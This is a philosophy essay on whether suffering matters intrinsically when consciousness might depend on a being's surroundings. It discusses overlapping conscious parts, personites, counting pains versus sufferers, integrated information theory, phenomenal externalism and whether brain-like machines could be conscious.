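Rachels thinks that if unpleasantness is extrinsic to unpleasant experiences, then those experiences aren't intrinsically bad. Hall seems to agree. In a passage Rachels quotes, he says that pain sensations are no more inherently bad than a messenger whom a ruler kills for bringing bad news. If so, suffering might seem to matter less than we thought.

This doesn't follow. Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. One is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from something else. The other is between things we value for their own sake and things we value for the sake of something else, such as their effects. A museum might value an El Greco for its own sake, not just because it attracts visitors, even though its reason for doing so is that El Greco painted it. A forger's perfect copy wouldn't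 have this value, so the value isn't intrinsic to the canvas.

In the same way, the woman's toothache could be bad because she wants it to stop and still be bad for its own sake. It would be bad even if it didn't keep her awake or lead to anything worse. The same sensation might be harmless in someone who didn't mind it. An attitudinal theorist can even say that her suffering is intrinsically bad. Rachels mentions the possibility that a pleasure isn't good by itself but forms an intrinsically good whole with whatever makes it pleasant. Similarly, if the woman's suffering consists of her sensation and her wanting it to stop, any duplicate of that whole could be just as bad.

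## Whose suffering counts if consciousness depends on surroundings

If an exact duplicate of the woman's suffering would be as bad as hers, it matters how many duplicates there are, and her body may already contain some. All of her except one finger has the same aching tooth and working brain that she would have if she lost that finger. If consciousness is intrinsic, this part of her suffers too, just as she would without the finger, and perhaps we should take its suffering into account. If consciousness is extrinsic, we can say that only the woman suffers, but then a being could lose its claim to our concern because of something that happened outside it.

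### How many parts a person has

Builes and Hare calculate how many of these beings there might be. They start from unrestricted composition, the view that any material things make up a further thing. On this view, Barack Obama's sunglasses and Jupiter make up an object. They also assume that people consist of finitely many simples, which have no smaller parts.

To choose a part of a person, we can go through the simples one at a time and either include each one or leave it out. If there are n simples, there are 2ⁿ ways of doing this. One of them leaves out everything, which gives us no object at all, so the number of parts is:

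2ⁿ − 1

A thing made of three simples therefore has seven parts: the three simples, the three pairs and the whole thing. A fourth simple makes 15. Each further simple doubles the number and adds one, because every existing part can occur with or without the new simple, and the new simple is also a part by itself.

The two authors call themselves Heavy and Light, and Heavy weighs about 20 kilograms more. A kilogram of human flesh contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, so Heavy has about 2 × 10²⁷ more atoms than Light. He therefore has at least 2 to the power of 2 × 10²⁷ times as many parts. Writing out this number with one digit on each atom would take about six kilograms of flesh.

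Most of these parts may not be conscious, and Heavy's left foot presumably isn't. But if consciousness depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, every part that intrinsically matches a possible conscious being is conscious, and Builes and Hare think Heavy must have vastly more of these parts than Light. They call this view the Lopsided Conscious Plenitude. The calculation also works if only brains are conscious, since a brain missing one of its quarks would presumably still be conscious. Brain size would then matter instead of body weight.

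### Learning metaphysics from the bathroom scales

Builes and Hare argue that your own weight might then be evidence for or against the plenitude. They compare it to waking up in a prison that you know is either the West Prison or the East Prison. You think there is a 50% chance that the two hold the same number of prisoners and a 50% chance that the West Prison holds 99 times as many as the East. Then you learn that you are in the East Prison. You had a 50% chance of being there if the numbers are equal, but only a 1% chance if they are unequal, so your confidence that they are unequal should fall from 50% to about 2% (1/51). If you had learned that you were in the West Prison, it should have risen to about 66% (99/149).

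We can treat the conscious beings in the authors' chairs like the prisoners. Let P be the confidence that both authors should have in the plenitude before they consider which of them they are, and let M be the number of conscious beings near Heavy for each one near Light. If the plenitude is true, the chance of being near Heavy is M/(M + 1). If it is false, the chance is 1/2. Once they take into account where they are, their confidence in the plenitude should be:

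Heavy: 2PM / (PM + M + 1 − P)

Light: 2P / (P + M + 1 − PM)

If P is 1/2 and M is enormous, Heavy's confidence rises to about 2/3 and Light's falls almost to zero.

Heavy can't stop there, because other people are heavier than he is. If the heaviest person on Earth weighs one gram more than the next heaviest, he has at least 2 to the power of 10²³ times as many parts, which is far more than everyone else's put together. The heaviest whale has far more than he does. If the plenitude were true, nearly all the conscious beings on Earth would be parts of that whale. You aren't part of a whale, so it seems you should be almost certain the plenitude is false.

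Both authors reject the argument, but at different steps. Light thinks that merely learning who or where you are should never change your confidence in a claim that isn't about you, such as one about which objects are conscious. An awkward consequence is that learning you are in the East Prison should not change your estimate of how many prisoners it holds.

Heavy denies that you should divide your confidence equally among all the conscious beings. He thinks that when you wonder who you are, you are asking which beings are aware of exactly these things. All the conscious parts of Heavy are aware of the same things, so there is no further question about which of them you are. You are either near Heavy or near Light, and these are equally likely whether or not the plenitude is true. This seems a better reply, since the conscious parts of one person, unlike prisoners, don't lead separate lives.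 It also suggests that these parts might not count separately in ethics.

### Who gets the painkiller

Simon thinks that overlapping subjects would have absurd ethical consequences. Cutter's *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* sets out Simon's principle of Hedonic Beneficence: if you can relieve the pain of either a smaller or a larger number of beings by the same amount, you should help the larger number, other things being equal. Suppose a woman and a heavier man have equally bad toothaches, and their dentist has only one dose of painkiller. If each conscious part counts, the dentist should give the dose to the man, because he has more such parts. The dentist should probably even treat him rather than a roomful of children.

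The extra beings might seem to make no difference if everyone had the same number of them. If the only conscious things in each chair were a person and a brain, it would still be better to help two people than one. Cutter replies that on many moral views the absolute number matters. Perhaps you don't have to let someone torture you to spare two strangers, but do have to if it would spare a million. If there are more sufferers than we thought, we might reach that limit sooner. (Your own chair would contain more sufferers too, though, so this depends on whether the limit is a number or a ratio.)

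Merricks raises the worry that getting a haircut would be like committing murder, because some of the beings in your chair would survive it and others wouldn't. It might even be suicide, since you couldn't be sure beforehand that you would survive.

Cutter uses consequences like these to argue against physicalism. Many parts of the woman are physically just like possible conscious beings, so if physicalism is true, they are conscious too. Dualists can avoid this by saying that her experiences belong to a single immaterial subject, or that under the laws connecting matter with experience, only the largest suitable thing has experiences. But some views other than standard physicalism have the same problem. In *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, Coleman (2025) writes that panpsychism, the view that consciousness pervades the cosmos, also seems to imply that each human organism contains various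 conscious subjects.

Cutter thinks we may sometimes reject a metaphysical view because it conflicts with our most basic moral beliefs. Arguing from ethics to a claim about what exists may seem backwards, and Cutter agrees that it sometimes fails. For example, if we discovered that recycling didn't help the environment, we couldn't reply that it must help because we ought to recycle.

The belief that we shouldn't favour heavy people may not be basic in this way. We formed it while assuming that each body contains one sufferer. If we learned that a heavy man's body contained thousands of people with separate lives, we might well decide that he should have the painkiller. So the argument depends on whether overlapping beings deserve separate concern.

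### Beings that end tonight

A similar problem arises for parts of a person's life. On four-dimensionalism, people extend through time as well as space, and a person's childhood is a part of her much as her hand is. She then also has a part that is just like her until tonight, when it ends. Mark Johnston calls these person-like parts of a life personites. *Are personites a problem for endurantists?* (2020) notes that some rival theories of persistence also imply that personites exist.

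Suppose the woman lets the dentist drill her tooth today so that she won't have toothache next year. The personite that ends tonight feels the drill and gets none of the benefit. We wouldn't normally think it right to do this to a woman who was going to die tonight, and the personite is very like such a woman.

In The ORB's interview *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*, Johnston defends the principle that if two beings are very alike, either both matter morally or neither does. He thinks that if personites exist, this principle would be disastrous for ordinary life. It would mean we should change as little as possible, because physical and psychological changes end many personites. We also shouldn't make sacrifices for our own future or for other people, because personites would bear the burden without consent or compensation. Nor should we make demanding promises, because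 these would burden personites that didn't exist when we made the promises.

Perhaps personites don't matter. Johnston compares this view to saying that white men just happen to be the people who matter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because someone who excludes a group of people ignores their pain, whereas nobody ignores a personite's pain, since it is also the woman's pain. But we may be ignoring the personite's claim to compensation.

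Perhaps personites don't exist, but Johnston asks how we could have discovered this, given that we might have evolved to care about beings that begin and end at different times from people. He also doesn't think we can dismiss the problem just because taking it seriously would make life unworkable. If you found out that other beings were in agony every time you moved, you couldn't ignore them just because you needed to move. He concludes that we have practical reasons to reject naturalism about ourselves, since the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true.

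Other philosophers have tried to avoid the problem without going so far. On stage theory, a person is strictly a momentary stage, so nothing that lasts all day could be a duplicate of a person. Noonan (2022) replies that we can rework Johnston's argument to threaten stage theory as much as the original threatens four-dimensionalists who think people last for years. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* accepts that more than one being in each life matters morally, but argues that this is compatible with ordinary ethics.

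In *More Temporal Properties, More Temporal Problems*, Soriani and Tullio reply to Montminy and Russo, who try to solve the problem of compensation by revising our understanding of temporal properties. One could say, for instance, that a personite will have healthy teeth next year if the woman will, even though next year isn't part of its life. But this doesn't seem to really compensate the personite.

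### Counting pains instead of sufferers

If we count pains and not sufferers, the heavy man's toothache counts once, however many beings feel it. Johnston thinks that hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only the balance of pleasure and pain matters, avoids the personite problem because it doesn't require compensating everyone who bears a burden. He rejects the theory as a mistaken and even "kind of evil" account of what is good. But we could count a shared pain once and still believe that other things matter, such as fairness and keeping promises.

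Cutter objects that counting pains treats people as mere containers for experiences. If one person is in severe pain, Cutter argues, it would surely be worse to make a second person feel that very same pain.

The second objection is that there may be as many pains as sufferers. If a pain is a subject's having a certain quality at a certain time, then different subjects must have different pains. If a pain is instead an event in the brain, then the same event minus the movement of one particle seems to be a pain too. This objection is easier to answer. We can count things that overlap almost completely as one, just as we say there is one cloud although many slightly different collections of droplets qualify as a cloud. We can count sufferers the same way, and Hedonic Beneficence is plausible only if we do.

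The first objection is more difficult, because two people could share one pain and little else. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan may be a real case of something like this. They are joined at the head, and sensory information seems to pass between their brains. Krista likes ketchup, but Tatiana doesn't and has tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. It is unclear whether the twins share a single taste or have two similar ones. But if they shared one toothache, it would seem about as bad as two, and it would be unfair to count it only once.

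The badness of a pain may depend largely on what it does to the rest of someone's mind, which would explain why the twins differ from the man and his parts. A toothache distracts and worries you, and stops you enjoying other things. The twins' toothache would do this to two people with different thoughts and plans, while the heavy man's would do it only once, because all his conscious parts share the same thoughts and plans. So the dentist would have no reason to prefer him to the woman. A haircut wouldn't be murder, since everyone's thoughts and feelings go on as before.

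Many cases will fall between these two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that the number of conscious subjects needn't be a definite whole number. There might be 7/8 of a subject, or 1.34 subjects, or no definite number. If they are right, a moral rule that requires an exact count of sufferers won't always work. A rule based on how much the sufferers' mental lives overlap could allow for degrees.

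This reply works less well for personites, because the problem there is who benefits, not how many beings feel the drill. The personite that ends tonight shares the woman's experiences today but not next year's. Still, someone will remember its day and carry out the plans it shares with her. If that is most of what we care about in our own survival, the personite loses much less than a woman who dies.

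Sider's view that parts of a person don't count as conscious gives us little reason to deny them moral status, because by his own account they have the same feelings as the whole person. As Cutter says, it is "cold comfort" to a being that it doesn't count as being in excruciating pain if it is intrinsically just like someone who is. Cutter accepts a similar view of tables, because nothing is better or worse off for being a table. To show that the woman's parts don't matter separately, we need to say either that they share her suffering or that they don't suffer at all.

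### Losing moral standing from a distance

IIT implies that the woman's parts don't suffer, because only the system with the most Φ is conscious. But on this theory people could lose their moral standing without any change in themselves. When engineers connect the last brain to Mørch's grid, they end the experiences of about a trillion people, nearly all of whom go on exactly as before.

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, describe a smaller case in which a device directly connects the brains of two people who are talking, and the connection gradually becomes stronger. Once the two brains together have more Φ than either has separately, both minds disappear and a single "Über-mind" replaces them. On this theory, turning up the device might be like killing two people and creating a third, though both bodies could go on talking. If someone later turned it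 down, we would have to ask whether the original people had come back.

Merricks thinks a single atom in a finger is irrelevant to whether certain other atoms make up a conscious being, and that events light years away are just as irrelevant if they don't affect those atoms. He says that if irrelevant facts can make the difference, we gain nothing by holding that consciousness is extrinsic.

A moral claim can depend on someone's surroundings. If you owe me money and pay it into my account while I'm asleep, I lose my claim on you although nothing in me has changed. But that claim came from a relation between us, while the woman's claim to a painkiller seems to come from the fact that her tooth hurts. If her tooth would still hurt when she became part of something larger, as it would on Sider's view, she would still have a claim to the painkiller, whether or not we called her conscious.

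On IIT, by contrast, her tooth would stop hurting, which would explain why she no longer needed a painkiller. It is hard to believe that a remote event could stop the pain, and this is an objection to the theory even before we consider ethics. The theory would also have strange practical consequences. A dentist would have to find out the size of the grid before deciding whether to numb her tooth. And the engineers could end a trillion toothaches by connecting one more brain, but only by ending the sufferers' consciousness, as death would.

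Merricks's point about relevance helps separate these cases. A strong connection between two brains would normally change what happens in both, so it wouldn't be surprising if it affected who was there to suffer. Adding one more brain at the far end of a grid doesn't change what happens in the others. An extrinsic theory that allowed only the first kind of dependence would be easier to accept, but IIT, as it stands, allows both.

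### A duplicate in the dentist's chair

Phenomenal externalism threatens the standing of a different group of beings. Suppose the woman's duplicate, who came into being a minute ago, sits down in the dentist's chair. If Dretske is right, she feels nothing. The dentist could drill without an anaesthetic and cause no pain, however loudly she screamed. He wouldn't even be acting against her wishes, because on this kind of theory a desire also needs a history. (On Tye's earlier theory she could feel the drill, so this problem wouldn't arise.)

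Most of us would be horrified to see this happen because we would believe that she was in agony, which Dretske's theory denies. So our reaction gives us little reason to reject the theory beyond the original conviction that duplicates must feel the same.

A defender of the theory can also explain why the dentist should use an anaesthetic. Even if the dentist were 95% confident that the duplicate felt nothing, a 5% chance of causing agony would be reason enough. Dretske also thinks that brain states can acquire functions through learning, so the duplicate might later begin to have experiences. She might then seem to remember the drilling and be terrified of dentists.

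However, neither reason is that the drilling hurts her now. If the dentist knew that the theory was true and that the duplicate would stop existing within the hour, he would have neither reason to spare her. And since learning is gradual, there may be no exact moment at which it would become wrong to treat her this way.

Requiring conscious beings to have the right kind of history doesn't remove the extra sufferers from the woman's chair, either. The part of her that includes everything except one finger has almost the same history as she does. Cutter makes a similar point about a brain recently removed from an ordinary person and put in a vat. It has the right kind of history, so an externalist can accept that it is conscious, but then has to explain why a matching brain inside someone's head isn't conscious too. Externalists may therefore have to deny that a screaming duplicate suffers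 and still find a way to count the overlapping beings that do suffer.

### Machines that behave like people

IIT also implies that two things could behave identically even if only one of them was conscious. Tononi and Koch consider feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Such a network has no Φ because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. But for any network with feedback loops, there is a feed-forward network, usually much larger, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps. A feed-forward network that matched a human brain's responses in this way would behave like a person but, according to IIT, would not be conscious.

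Tononi and Koch also think that an ordinary digital computer running a detailed simulation of a human brain wouldn't be conscious as we are. A computer that simulates a giant star doesn't bend the space around it, and they think a simulated brain doesn't produce consciousness either. In their view, consciousness depends on how the computer's physical parts affect each other. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would form many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. They allow that hardware structured more like a brain might one day approach our level of consciousness.

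A machine could lack moral standing because of its internal wiring, whatever its surroundings. If integrated information theory is right, a computer that begged us to stop hurting it might feel nothing, while a silent circuit with the right feedback loops might be suffering.
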